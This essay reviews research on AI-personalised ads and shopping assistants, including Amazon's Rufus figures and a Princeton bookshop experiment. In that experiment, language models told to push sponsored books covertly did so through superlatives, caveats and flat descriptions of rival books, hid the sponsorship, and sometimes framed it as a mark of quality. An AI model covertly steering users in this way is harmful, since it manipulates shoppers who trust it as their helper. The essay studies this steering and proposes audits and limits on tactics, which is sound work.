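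Meta's system also decides who sees an ad, and the wording affects that decision. When El Fraihi and colleagues set no target group, the image alone reached a 62.7% male audience. Adding text in a tone meant for women lowered this to 54.4%. Text in a tone meant for older adults cut older adults' share of the audience from 14.1% to 8.1%, the opposite of what an advertiser would want. A personalised ad on such a platform could therefore gain or lose clicks because different people saw it, so the researchers do not treat their results as the effect of wording on individual readers. The test also covers only age and sex, which are much cruder than a purchase history, and it promoted a free article.

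Ads inside a chatbot's answers resemble a shopping assistant's pitch more closely. Meguellati and colleagues summarise a 179-participant experiment by Tang and colleagues on personalised ads that a chatbot worked into its replies. People often failed to notice unlabelled ads. When the ads were labelled, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. The experiment compared labelled with unlabelled ads, so it cannot show how much the personalisation contributed.

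### Wider evidence from personality, politics and charity

The experiments in this part are useful because several compared personalised text with generic text, which the product studies often did not do. However, none used purchase histories, and most did not involve selling anything.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) is one of the main sources for the view that personalisation works. The researchers had early OpenAI models write ads and political appeals for particular personalities, political leanings or moral values, and tested them on 1,788 people across seven studies. Matching messages to personality worked most reliably for openness and extraversion, and did not work for agreeableness.

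In one study of 192 people, more extraverted participants were willing to pay more for an iPhone after seeing an ad written for extraverts. Each standard deviation of extraversion, roughly the gap between an average person and someone more extraverted than 84% of people, was associated with an extra $33 on a scale that ended at $1,000. The researchers then ran a stricter version in which each of 320 people saw only one ad. People still rated the ad as more effective when it matched their personality, but the match made no significant difference to how much they would pay. Extraverts were willing to pay more whichever ad they saw, and the same kind of difference between people may explain the openness result in Meguellati and colleagues' experiment.

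Most of these studies compared matching ads with mismatched ones. Only the last, with 297 people, used generic ads. ChatGPT wrote each participant ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers, based on their most distinctive trait, and the researchers compared these with ads from a prompt that named only the product. Matz and colleagues present the result as further support for personalisation, but the generic prompt asked only for a short ad, with no instruction to make it as persuasive as possible.

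Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave the generic text a better chance of persuading readers. Whether or not GPT-4 had information about the reader, they told it that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect. It wrote messages of about 200 words on four issues, including digital privacy and sanctions on China. Of the 8,587 people in the United States who took part, some received a message based on their own details, such as age, occupation and party. Others received a generic message, a message based on details that were not theirs, or no message.

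Compared with people who read nothing, support for the message's position was higher by

- 6.20 percentage points after a generic message
- 4.83 points after a correctly tailored message
- 3.12 points after a wrongly tailored message.

Overall, the generic message was more persuasive than the correctly tailored one, but the difference was not significant. The generic message was significantly more persuasive on two of the four issues, including sanctions on China, where it added 11.94 points and the tailored one added 7.29. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about a reader worked no better than giving it one.

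The apparent effect of tailoring also depends heavily on the comparison. If Hackenburg and Margetts had left out the generic message, tailoring would have appeared to add 1.71 points, the gap between correct and incorrect details, though that gap was not significant either. Compared with the generic message, tailoring appears to reduce persuasion by 1.37 points.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations for finding no clear benefit from personalisation. The best arguments for a policy may be good for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or it may have captured the average opinion of, say, older Democrats but produced messages for a stereotype that fitted few of them. In a 2024 reply to Teeny and Matz, who had warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that it does not rule out a benefit from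 other models or methods.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in two studies of controversial American issues. Neither customised messages nor messages that drew the reader into an exchange were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. By contrast, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a benefit from matching in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. In the first part of their work, 440 people and then another 804 rated ten real political ads from Facebook. For each reader *i* and ad *j*, the researchers calculated

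distance = |z(openness of i) − z(openness of j)|

where z puts the reader's personality score and the ad's score on a common scale. A reader at 1.0 and an ad at 0.8 are 0.2 apart, which is a close match. People found closely matching ads more persuasive. This again compares good matches with poor ones, and it measures opinions of the ads instead of any change in political views.

#### Conversations and donations

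Personalisation might help more in a conversation than in a single message, because the model can adapt as it goes. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, which in some debates received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. In debates where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 with these details beat human opponents about 64% of the time. Without the details, its advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that personalisation helps, but the 64% figure compares personalised GPT-4 with humans rather than with GPT-4 lacking the details, and one comparison can be significant and another not even if the true difference between them is small.

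The far larger *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) tested this more directly. Almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade, and telling it to rely on facts and evidence, had much bigger effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Training on winning sales pitches had a similar effect on accuracy in tests with simulated customers.

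Donating is closer to shopping because people give up money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read six short posts for cancer charities, half written by GPT-4.5 and half by people, and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Each participant saw generic posts, posts written for people of their own age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and posts written for people unlike them. The writing instructions differed only in the line that described the audience, and the charities rotated between conditions so that an appealing charity could not favour one kind of post.

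Two experiments by Caffier and colleagues come close to a fair test of message tailoring, and their results are mixed. They report a penalty for false personalisation in the first, with 658 people, and a gain from personalisation in the second, with 642. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than human ones in both. Shops could face a similar penalty, because their records can easily describe the wrong person when a customer buys presents or shares an account. Ten cents is also a small amount to give up, so the results are weak evidence about a purchase of several hundred dollars.

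### What reviews of many experiments add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. Two from 2025 seem to contradict each other on personalisation.

Yeo, Chu and Li combined 53 experiments in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (2025) and concluded that personalised ads generally persuade better than generic ones. The experiments had over 11,000 participants and the average effect was modest, according to MediaCat UK's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*. Ads based on people's real data, such as their browsing, had significantly stronger effects. There was no significant effect when participants were only asked to imagine a personalised ad. Personalisation helped in commercial advertising but not in political or charity appeals.

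*The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies of a narrower method, which infers people's personality from their online behaviour and tailors messages to it. The inferences captured only about 5% of the variation in personality, and the tailored messages had a negligible effect on behaviour. After allowing for flaws in the studies, Perla and colleagues put the effectiveness of the whole process close to zero.

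Both conclusions can be right, because data on behaviour can improve an ad without being used to infer personality. Knowing that someone bought hiking boots is a better guide to whether they want a tent than guessing from the boots that they are high in openness. This counts against systems such as GRAVITY, which rely partly on an inferred personality.

The stronger effect that Yeo and colleagues found for real data suggests that purchase histories could help, but some of it may come from choosing which product to advertise to each person. Advertisers typically use browsing records to make that choice, and a person who has been looking at tents will respond better to an ad for a tent than to one for a kettle. An average across such studies can include that advantage even if the wording contributes nothing.

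*The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, another 2025 meta-analysis sometimes cited in this debate, combined eight studies with 20,184 participants and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. It measures how well models persuade in general, not what personalisation adds, so a shop cannot use it to judge whether to give a model its customers' records.

### The results together

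| Study | People | Personal data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Kumar | 21,328 | Purchase history | Generic video with a different message | Click-through rate up 6.5 points |
| Meguellati and colleagues, first experiment | 400 | Personality | Human-written ads for the same traits | 51.1% to 48.9% |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | About 12,700 reached | Age or sex | Generic text | No consistent gain |
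| Tang and colleagues | 179 | Chat | Same kind of ads with a label | Less trust when labelled |
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | Personality, politics, values | Mostly mismatched text | Higher ratings, mixed results on willingness to pay |
| Simchon and colleagues, first part | 1,244 | Personality | Less well-matched ads | Higher ratings |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Demographics, politics | Equally persuasive instructions without the data | 4.83 points against 6.20, not significant |
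| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Demographics, politics | Human opponent | Ahead in 64% of debates without a tie |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | About 77,000 | Personal details and views | Models without personalisation | Gain of under 1 point |
| Caffier and colleagues | 658 and 642 | Demographics, politics, religiosity | Generic text from the same instructions | Gain in the second experiment |
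| Yeo and colleagues | 53 experiments | Various | Generic ads | Modest gain |
| Perla and colleagues | 41 studies | Personality inferred online | Various | Close to zero |

Kapoor and Kumar's is the only individual experiment in the table that used real purchase histories, and it changed both the subject and the wording of the message. None of the experiments gave shoppers two texts by a language model about the same product, one written using their purchase history and one written without it.

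Much of the disagreement comes from differences in study design, as Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz also point out in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*. Personality matching succeeds most clearly in studies that compare matched ads with mismatched ones and ask people for their opinion. The effect shrinks or disappears when the comparison is a strong generic text, or when people have to say what they would pay. Ratings respond more because people can recognise that an ad suits them, and rate it highly, without wanting the product any more than before.

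Another difference is that a purchase history can give a model more useful information than demographic data does. Knowing that someone is 60 and male gives a model little to say about a policy or a travel article beyond a stereotype. A purchase history might include a customer's remark that their last tent leaked, which points to a specific feature this buyer cares about. Personal data could therefore improve a sales pitch more than the political experiments suggest. But many histories contain too little detail for this, and a pitch that says only "you've bought outdoor gear before" offers no more than a good generic text.

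The models in these experiments are also out of date, since none is from 2026. Hackenburg and Margetts expected their result to be a lower bound for what personalisation could achieve. But the gap between personalised and generic pitches won't necessarily widen with better models, because a model that could make better use of a customer's record would also write a better generic pitch.

### Why a personal text might persuade

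Relevance is the best-supported explanation for why personalised ads persuade people. Yeo and colleagues found that the ads worked because they seemed relevant to the people who saw them. For example, a vacuum pitch that mentions pet hair gives a dog owner a reason to keep reading. But the statistical analysis depends on how relevant people said an ad was, and people may call an ad relevant because they already like it.

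The JAR Inside the Research Podcast, from the journal that published Yeo and colleagues' review, suggests a related benefit of personalisation, which is that people respond to feeling understood. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment offers a small test of this, because it asked readers what sort of person would find the message persuasive. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to answer someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. GPT-4 had instructions to hide the tailoring, and it seems to have done this so well that few readers could have felt understood. A personalised endorsement mentions the customer's past openly, so it has more chance of making the customer feel understood.

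A pitch can also imply what kind of person the customer is. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, call this an implied social label. If people know that an advertiser chose an ad because of their behaviour, they can treat it as a judgement about themselves. In one of the paper's studies, people who believed that an ad for an environmentally friendly product reflected their own browsing came to see themselves as greener. They also became more interested in the product and more willing to support an environmental charity that the ad had not mentioned.

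The effect depended on the label being plausible. An ad did not make someone with no history of green behaviour feel green. A plausible label can change what the customer wants, whereas relevance requires the shop to find out what the customer already wants.

Personalised endorsements are full of such labels. In the WhatsApp experiment, the retailer congratulated a customer on her eco-friendly living because she had bought a dishwashing liquid, and Gemini inferred that the tote bag's buyer had a taste for "elegant accents". If Summers and colleagues are right, a customer may accept a flattering inference and then shop accordingly, even if it was wrong when the model made it. Nobody has tested this with labels that a language model wrote from real purchases. Kapoor and Kumar's results can't be used to tell whether the customer clicked because of the label, her name or the cleaning sheets.

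### When the message shows too much

The same openness can put customers off. A shop may lose a sale by writing "you've moved up two clothing sizes since spring", even if the remark is accurate and relevant.

The Advertising Research Foundation's *The Inverted U-Shaped Effect of Personalization on Consumer Attitudes* (2025) summarises three experiments on AI-generated ads for travel, sports drinks and smart speakers. People liked moderately personalised ads best. Ads with little personalisation seemed less useful, and highly personalised ads seemed threatening and reduced trust. The pattern was stronger among people who worried more about privacy.

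Yeo and colleagues' review appears to be evidence against this, since personalisation did not significantly increase how intrusive people found the ads, and intrusiveness did not explain how persuasive they were. But an average over 53 experiments can hide a backlash against the most personalised ads, particularly if few of the experiments tested such ads. The review also found that covert personalisation, which uses someone's online behaviour without drawing attention to it, worked better than overt methods such as addressing them by name. The WhatsApp videos used customers' names and still got more clicks than generic videos, although a covert version might have done even better.

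Telling people how an ad was made does not always weaken the effect of personalisation. In one study of 471 people, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads, and told others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither message significantly weakened the preference for matching ads. However, these participants learned about a general technique, and the ads contained nothing about their own lives, whereas a pitch that cites a past order shows the customer what the shop has on file.

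A shop that wants the benefit of personalisation without the backlash therefore has an incentive to use a customer's purchase history without mentioning it. Amazon's edited product titles already do this. Customers are less likely to feel watched, but they also aren't given an explanation that they could check or correct.

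## Steering shoppers towards sponsored products

Most experiments so far have pitched products that a recommender system ranked highly or that researchers picked. A shop can also promote a sponsored product, which is one that somebody pays or instructs it to promote. The choice of product then no longer depends only on the customer's interest, and a pitch that explains the choice by the customer's purchase history leaves out the role of money.

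A simple system of this kind might rank products by

ranking score = predicted fit + λ × expected payment

where λ sets how much the payment counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the family tent has a predicted fit of 0.74 and earns no payment, while a rival tent has a fit of 0.60 and an expected payment of 0.40. If λ is 0, the family tent ranks first. If λ is 0.5, the rival wins with 0.80. The language model then receives the rival tent and the customer's history, and writes that it will suit a family that hikes.

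The removal test also works here, with the payment removed instead of the boots. If the rival tent drops to second place without the payment, the payment was a cause of the recommendation. A pitch that mentions only the boots then gives an incomplete reason at best.

Shops have sold prominent positions for years. On a search results page, a sponsored listing is a separate item that shoppers can scroll past, block or learn to recognise, although many people still fail to spot ads. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) argue that a conversation removes that separation because the same model answers the question and chooses which products to mention and how to describe them. When a shopper asks which of two tents is warmer, the model may have instructions to sell one of them.

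### Paid placement in assistants

Amazon sells two kinds of advertising in Alexa for Shopping, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). Sponsored ads show products and brands in the assistant's conversations. Sponsored prompts appear in search results and on product pages, and clicking one opens a conversation about the advertised product or brand. Existing ad campaigns are automatically eligible for both. On Echo devices, Amazon also includes brand messages in spoken dialogue. A customer who says "show me mirrorless cameras" sees a sponsored camera among the results, and can ask about it or add it to the cart by voice.

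Amazon gives advertisers the example of a customer who tells Alexa they need the best lamp for their child's room, and calls this "a fundamentally engaging advertising moment". The customer, however, is asking for advice. A lamp whose maker has bought an ad may be the best one, but the customer has no easy way to check.

Amazon Ads says its records of shopping, browsing and buying help advertisers reach people with products that match their needs and preferences. It does not say in the announcement whether the assistant describes sponsored products differently from unsponsored ones, or whether it has instructions to favour them. The Princeton experiment described below suggests that such descriptions and instructions matter far more than where the product appears.

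Amazon's advertising revenue rose 11% from a year earlier to $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Growth had been 22% a year before. Andy Jassy told analysts that outside shopping agents had not caused the slowdown. He expects growth in the high teens over the holiday quarter, Constantin reports.

Amazon has planned to earn money from ads in Rufus, its shopping assistant, since at least early 2025. Internal documents from that time projected that Rufus would indirectly contribute over $700 million to that year's operating profit and $1.2 billion by 2027, partly through ads in its replies. *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* (Smith, 2025) repeats these figures from Business Insider. A pitch deck leaked in March 2026 presented Rufus to advertisers as a way to reach people close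 to buying, according to eMarketer's *Rufus Trends & Statistics*.

Advertisers have more to gain or lose from the text-message version of the assistant, because a text has room for only a few products. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, points out that those products will get almost all the attention. Amazon's announcement of the service did not mention advertising.

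General chatbots are moving in the same direction. ChatGPT began linking to online shops in August 2024, and the links were unpaid at first. By early 2026, Google had put ads in its AI search summaries and OpenAI was testing ads in ChatGPT. Salvi and colleagues note that the industry had earlier described advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". They link the change to the expense of training and running language models, and to usage growing faster than revenue.

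### What Amazon's sales figures measure

Amazon has published several figures for what its assistant does for sales:

| Announced | Figure |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Customers who use Rufus while shopping are 60% more likely to buy |
| October 2025 | Rufus is expected to bring in over $10 billion a year in extra sales |
| February 2026 | Rufus brought in nearly $12 billion in extra annualised sales during 2025 |
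| October 2026 | US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who do not |

The 60% and 50% figures compare users of the assistant with non-users, and the users may have been closer to buying from the start. Such a difference can produce the whole 60% gap, as in the invented example below, where half of the determined shoppers and a tenth of the casual ones buy something, whether or not they use the assistant.

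| | 1,000 users of the assistant | 1,000 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Determined shoppers | 550, of whom 275 buy | 250, of whom 125 buy |
| Casual shoppers | 450, of whom 45 buy | 750, of whom 75 buy |
| Total purchases | 320 | 200 |

Users are 60% more likely to buy, even though the assistant has no effect on anyone. The same reasoning applies to spending per order. It also applies to Amazon's report that customers who explore items with Alexa+ make three times as many purchases on their devices as with the older Alexa, since the first people to adopt a new assistant may be keener shoppers.

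Amazon calls the sales in the $10 billion and $12 billion figures "incremental", which suggests that Rufus caused them. According to Smith, Amazon arrived at the first figure by tracking purchases that follow from a conversation with Rufus, including delayed ones, over a rolling period of seven days. A customer who has already settled on a tent, asks Rufus on Monday whether it is waterproof and buys it on Thursday could therefore count. Smith's account gives no method for subtracting the purchases that people would have made anyway, which Amazon would need to do to measure incremental sales.

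Even at face value, the $12 billion in extra sales is a small part of Amazon's business. Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $716.9 billion for 2025, including $128.7 billion from cloud computing. The extra sales would be about 2% of the remaining $588.2 billion, if the two figures count sales in the same way.

Outside analysts have also had trouble telling whether Rufus causes extra sales. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, followed the Amazon app through November 2025 and found that purchases by people using Rufus grew faster than other purchases on several Sundays and on Black Friday. Greider (2025), in *Retail Embraces AI*, took the Sunday peaks as a sign that Rufus contributed to the extra sales, but also asked whether its users were simply already more likely to buy.

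The growing use of Rufus may be a further explanation. By her own figures, the share of app sessions that involved Rufus rose from 30% at the start of the month to 40% on Black Friday. If Rufus had no effect and every session was equally likely to end in a purchase, that shift alone would raise purchases with Rufus by a third and cut the others by a seventh. Sensor Tower's later analysis of 60,000 US shoppers, *From Scroll to Sold*, describes activity in Rufus sessions as more "intent-driven", as one would expect if determined shoppers are the ones who use it.

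Amazon could test whether the assistant increases total spending by hiding it from a random group of customers for a few weeks. Amazon Ads comes closer to this kind of test with its claim that adding prompts to one type of ad raises conversions by 6%. That figure compares an ad with and without the prompts, but Amazon Ads does not say whether Amazon assigned them at random.

None of these figures could show whether the assistant steers shoppers towards sponsored products, however well Amazon measured them. If it persuades a thousand people to buy a sponsored tent instead of a better one at the same price, total sales stay the same. Detecting this steering requires an experiment that tracks which product people choose.

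### The Princeton bookshop

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reported an early experiment of this kind. According to Salvi and colleagues, the early work used simple choices between two options or constrained laboratory settings. Francesco Salvi, who had also led the debate experiment with GPT-4, and his colleagues wanted a large catalogue and a realistic shop.

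Salvi and his colleagues at Princeton University built an online bookshop with 5,495 Kindle titles. The books came from two lists of readers' favourites on the review site Goodreads and cost $7.40 on average. The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the US who regularly read ebooks and told them to choose one book, which they would receive after the study.

When a participant described what they wanted, the software compared an embedding of the request with an embedding of each book and retrieved the closest matches. It then marked a random fifth of the retrieved books as sponsored, which was one book in every set of five in chat and two of the ten results on each page of the search engine.

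Because books were marked as sponsored at random, the sponsored books were on average as good and as relevant as the others. Without any promotion, people would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time, so a higher share would have to come from the promotion.

The researchers compared five versions of the shop:

- **Search.** An ordinary search engine put the sponsored books at the top of each page, with no label.
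- **Placement in chat.** A language model displayed the books in a row with the sponsored one first. Each book kept its original description, and the model had instructions to ignore which one was sponsored.
- **Persuasion.** The model wrote its own description of each book and had instructions to push the sponsored one strongly without revealing that it was sponsored.
- **Persuasion with labels.** The model pushed just as hard, but sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label and the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products.
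- **Concealed persuasion.** The model had instructions to push the sponsored book subtly, so that participants would not notice.

In the four chat versions, the software randomly assigned each participant one of five models. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235b). All date from 2025, and the leading companies have since replaced theirs.

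| Version | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 402 | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Placement in chat | 403 | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 400 | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 403 | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues found that 22.4% of shoppers chose sponsored products on a search page and 26.8% did in a chat, a difference that was not significant. Telling the model to persuade shoppers raised the share to 61.2%, with no significant differences between the five models.

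The labels and the warning lowered the share by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, although the researchers had predicted a significant drop. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the data do not rule out a useful effect. But even a 15-point drop would leave the sponsored books' share far above the 20% expected by chance. The researchers also collected data for the labelled and concealed versions in February 2026 and for the other three in January, so differences between the two groups of participants could have affected the comparison.

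### What shoppers noticed

To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Anyone who answered yes marked the books they thought the system had favoured. The accuracy score is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

With persuasion, only 22.3% of participants reported a bias. Of the books those participants marked, 80.1% were sponsored, so their suspicions were usually right. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall accuracy of 17.9%. Unfamiliarity with the technology does not explain why so few reported a bias, as about three-quarters of all participants used an AI assistant at least a few times a week.

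The 35.1% accuracy for the labelled version is harder to interpret because participants were asked about bias, and someone could know which book was an ad and still think the assistant's advice was fair. This could explain why accuracy seems so low for people who had read a warning and could see the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar, that people noticed the label without connecting it to the model's arguments. If so, shoppers can learn from a label that a company has paid, but not that a model instructed to sell wrote both the text beside it and the less enthusiastic text about the other four books.

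Participants rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both neutral placement and persuasion, compared with 3.85 for the search engine. A shop that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore not detect that its assistant had been steering people.

#### The book or a dollar

The researchers then let everyone choose between keeping their book and taking a one-dollar bonus. If the models had talked people into books they did not want, those people should have been more likely to take the dollar. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let participants choose again.

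| Version | Kept the book | Change after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Placement in chat | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

The differences in the first column are not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models really convinced participants, because those who were talked into a book valued it at least as much as other participants valued theirs.

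That conclusion needs some caution. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that would have cost several dollars, so most did not feel strongly about their choice in any version of the shop. Books were also marked as sponsored at random, so on average they matched the request about as well as the others in their set of five, and participants lost little by being steered to them. The experiment did not test promotion of products that are worse or more expensive than the alternatives, which is when a company has most to gain from it.

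The drop after the debriefing looks small because it is a share of all participants, most of whom had already taken the dollar. Of the roughly 152 people who kept their book after open persuasion, 26 (about one in six) gave it up after the debriefing, compared with 10 of about 133 in the search engine group. The drop was almost the same when sponsored products were labelled, even though those participants had known about the sponsorship from the start. They may have been reacting to the debriefing, in which they were told that the study was about manipulation.

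### Praise for one book, doubts about the rest

To find out how the models steered people, the researchers sorted the tactics in 1,207 conversations into eleven types, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. Three newer language models checked every book description for each tactic, and the researchers counted a tactic only if all three found it.

The figures below are for open persuasion. Each is the share of sponsored descriptions that used a tactic minus the share of other descriptions that used it.

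| Tactic | Difference |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | +96 points |
| Linking the book to the reader's tastes | +65 points |
| Plausible praise that the catalogue could not confirm | +43 points |
| Citing the book's popularity as a reason to read it | +33 points |
| Claims that the catalogue showed to be false | +3 points |
| Flat descriptions that gave no reason for interest | −42 points |
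| Caveats and warnings | −55 points |

Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Outright lies were rare, although the instructions did not forbid them. The books could be promoted mostly with vague praise, which is as hard to disprove as the unsupported claims in REGEN's pitches.

The researchers next looked at which tactics went with success. Their statistical model has roughly this form:

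chance of choosing a sponsored book = baseline + Σₖ βₖ × Δₖ

For each tactic *k*, Δₖ measures how much more the model used it for the sponsored book than for the others in that conversation, and βₖ is the associated increase in the chance of success. The baseline depends on the language model and the version of the shop.

Caveats about other books had the largest coefficient, 20.9 points. If a model added caveats to half the other books and to none of the sponsored ones, Δ would be 0.5, and the chance that the participant chose a sponsored book would be about 10 points higher. The next largest coefficients were 18.9 points for flat descriptions of other books and 11.8 for linking the book to the reader's tastes, which was the only one of the six promotional tactics with a significant association. The margins of error overlap considerably, so the order of these three tactics is less certain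 than the finding that all three are associated with choosing a sponsored book.

These are associations, because the models selected when to use each tactic. A participant who describes their tastes in detail gives the model more information for personalising its pitch and may also be easier to please, which would make personalisation look more effective than it is. The models used superlatives for nearly every sponsored book, so there were hardly any conversations without them for comparison, and the lack of an association does not show that superlatives are useless.

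Still, methods for checking whether a pitch is true can miss this pattern because they examine one pitch at a time. In the bookshop, much of the steering may have come from what the model wrote about the other books. An evaluator that checks facts would pass "A thriller set in Norway" because it is accurate. The problem is visible only when that description is compared with the three enthusiastic sentences about the sponsored thriller.

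### From free books to real purchases

The experiment had no purchase histories, so when a model linked a book to a reader's tastes, it used what the reader had just typed. A shop could refer to last month's order or an old review, but the experiments on message tailoring give little reason to think this would add much to a strong general pitch. Salvi and colleagues expect choosing whom to show a product to matter more. They picked sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would promote its book to people likely to enjoy it, so persuasion in a real shop could work even better.

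Other features of the study probably made persuasion easier. The book was free, and people think harder when they spend their own money. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which removed a defence that shoppers normally have. The study covered only one type of product and one visit. Over repeated visits, a customer may trust the assistant less after it recommends a dull novel, or come to rely on it after several good suggestions.

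The experiment differs most from a real shop in its instructions. The models had instructions to "really strongly persuade the user towards sponsored products", and Amazon has not said that it instructs its assistant to do this. If Amazon only sells positions in the list, the closest comparison is the version with neutral placement, where 26.8% chose a sponsored book.

The experiment also gives some evidence of how models behave when a sponsor's interests conflict with the user's. All five models favoured the sponsor. In the two versions without labels, however, the models were told that participants had agreed to be deceived, so their obedience does not show that they would deceive shoppers who had not agreed. In the labelled version, the models were not told this but used almost exactly the same tactics, and some presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

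The models that made false claims in *Evolving Deception* and baseless commitments in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* also had a reason to put the seller first, but they openly acted for a seller. A shopping assistant presents itself as the customer's helper, so people have less reason to be wary.

### Separation, audits and limits on tactics

Salvi and colleagues consider labels necessary but far from sufficient, and propose three further measures. They tested none of them directly, but parts of their experiment are relevant to each.

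Their first proposal is to separate recommendation from commercial objectives. The version with neutral placement partly tests this. The sponsor got the first position, but the model was told to ignore the sponsorship, and the descriptions stayed the same. The model used almost identical language for sponsored and other books, and sponsored books gained only a few points over chance. Keeping the sponsor's interest out of the text therefore seems to prevent most of the steering, but it does not make the remaining influence visible, since detection accuracy was only 3.6%.

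Separating advertising from recommendations would mean keeping payments out of both the ranking and the writing, and showing ads separately. Using two programs, as in FLARE with Gemma, would not be enough, because if payments influence the program that picks the product, the program that writes the pitch will still give a sincere-sounding reason for it. Full separation would also remove much of what makes advertising in a conversation attractive to advertisers.

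The second proposal is for independent auditors to examine the assistant's instructions and behaviour. In the bookshop, an auditor would only have needed to read the prompt. But a model trained to raise sales could learn to favour products with high margins without being instructed to.

Auditors would then have to test behaviour, which they could do with the Princeton method. They would mark products as sponsored at random, collect the assistant's descriptions and compare them. Even when the persuasion was concealed, descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer on average, and the models added caveats to other books far more often. A single shopper sees too few descriptions to notice these differences, but an auditor with several hundred conversations could. The shop would have to cooperate, because outsiders cannot normally change which products count as sponsored or see the logs.

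The third proposal is to restrict the persuasive techniques that a shopping assistant may use. The concealed version unintentionally came close to testing this, because the models used their more obvious tactics less when told to be subtle. The gap in personalisation fell from 65 points to 33, and the gap in flat descriptions from 42 to 8. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. In the researchers' statistical analysis, differences in tactics and writing style accounted for over 90% of that drop, which suggests that limits on tactics could weaken steering considerably.

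The toned-down models still sold twice as many sponsored books as chance would predict, and fewer people noticed the steering. A rule against the most blatant tactics might therefore leave shoppers with steering that is harder to recognise. Similarly, in experiments by Williams and colleagues, filtering harmful conversations out of the training data sometimes led the model to learn subtler tactics instead. A ban on false claims would change even less, because the bookshop models hardly relied on them. A rule requiring the assistant to describe competing products in similar detail would target the tactics most closely associated with success, and auditors could check compliance by counting words and caveats. The rule would still need testing with real shoppers, since a model could write equally long descriptions but choose duller details for the unsponsored products.

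## When a personalised pitch is manipulation

A shop influences a customer when it steers them towards a sponsored tent or truthfully tells them a tent is waterproof, but few people would call both manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several ways to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence. Personalised endorsements are hard cases for all of them, because a pitch can be accurate in every sentence and still take unfair advantage of the reader.

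### Hidden influence, faulty reasons and indifference

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but they know what is happening. A manipulated person doesn't know what is steering them. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how people decide, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, and the danger grows when they can target one person's particular weaknesses. The definition requires only that the influence be hidden, although in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) the same three philosophers make exploiting weaknesses part of their definition of online manipulation.

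On this account, people can manipulate someone with true statements. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who want someone to drink less and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where that person will see them. The articles are accurate and the person benefits, but the friends' plan is still manipulative because it is secret.

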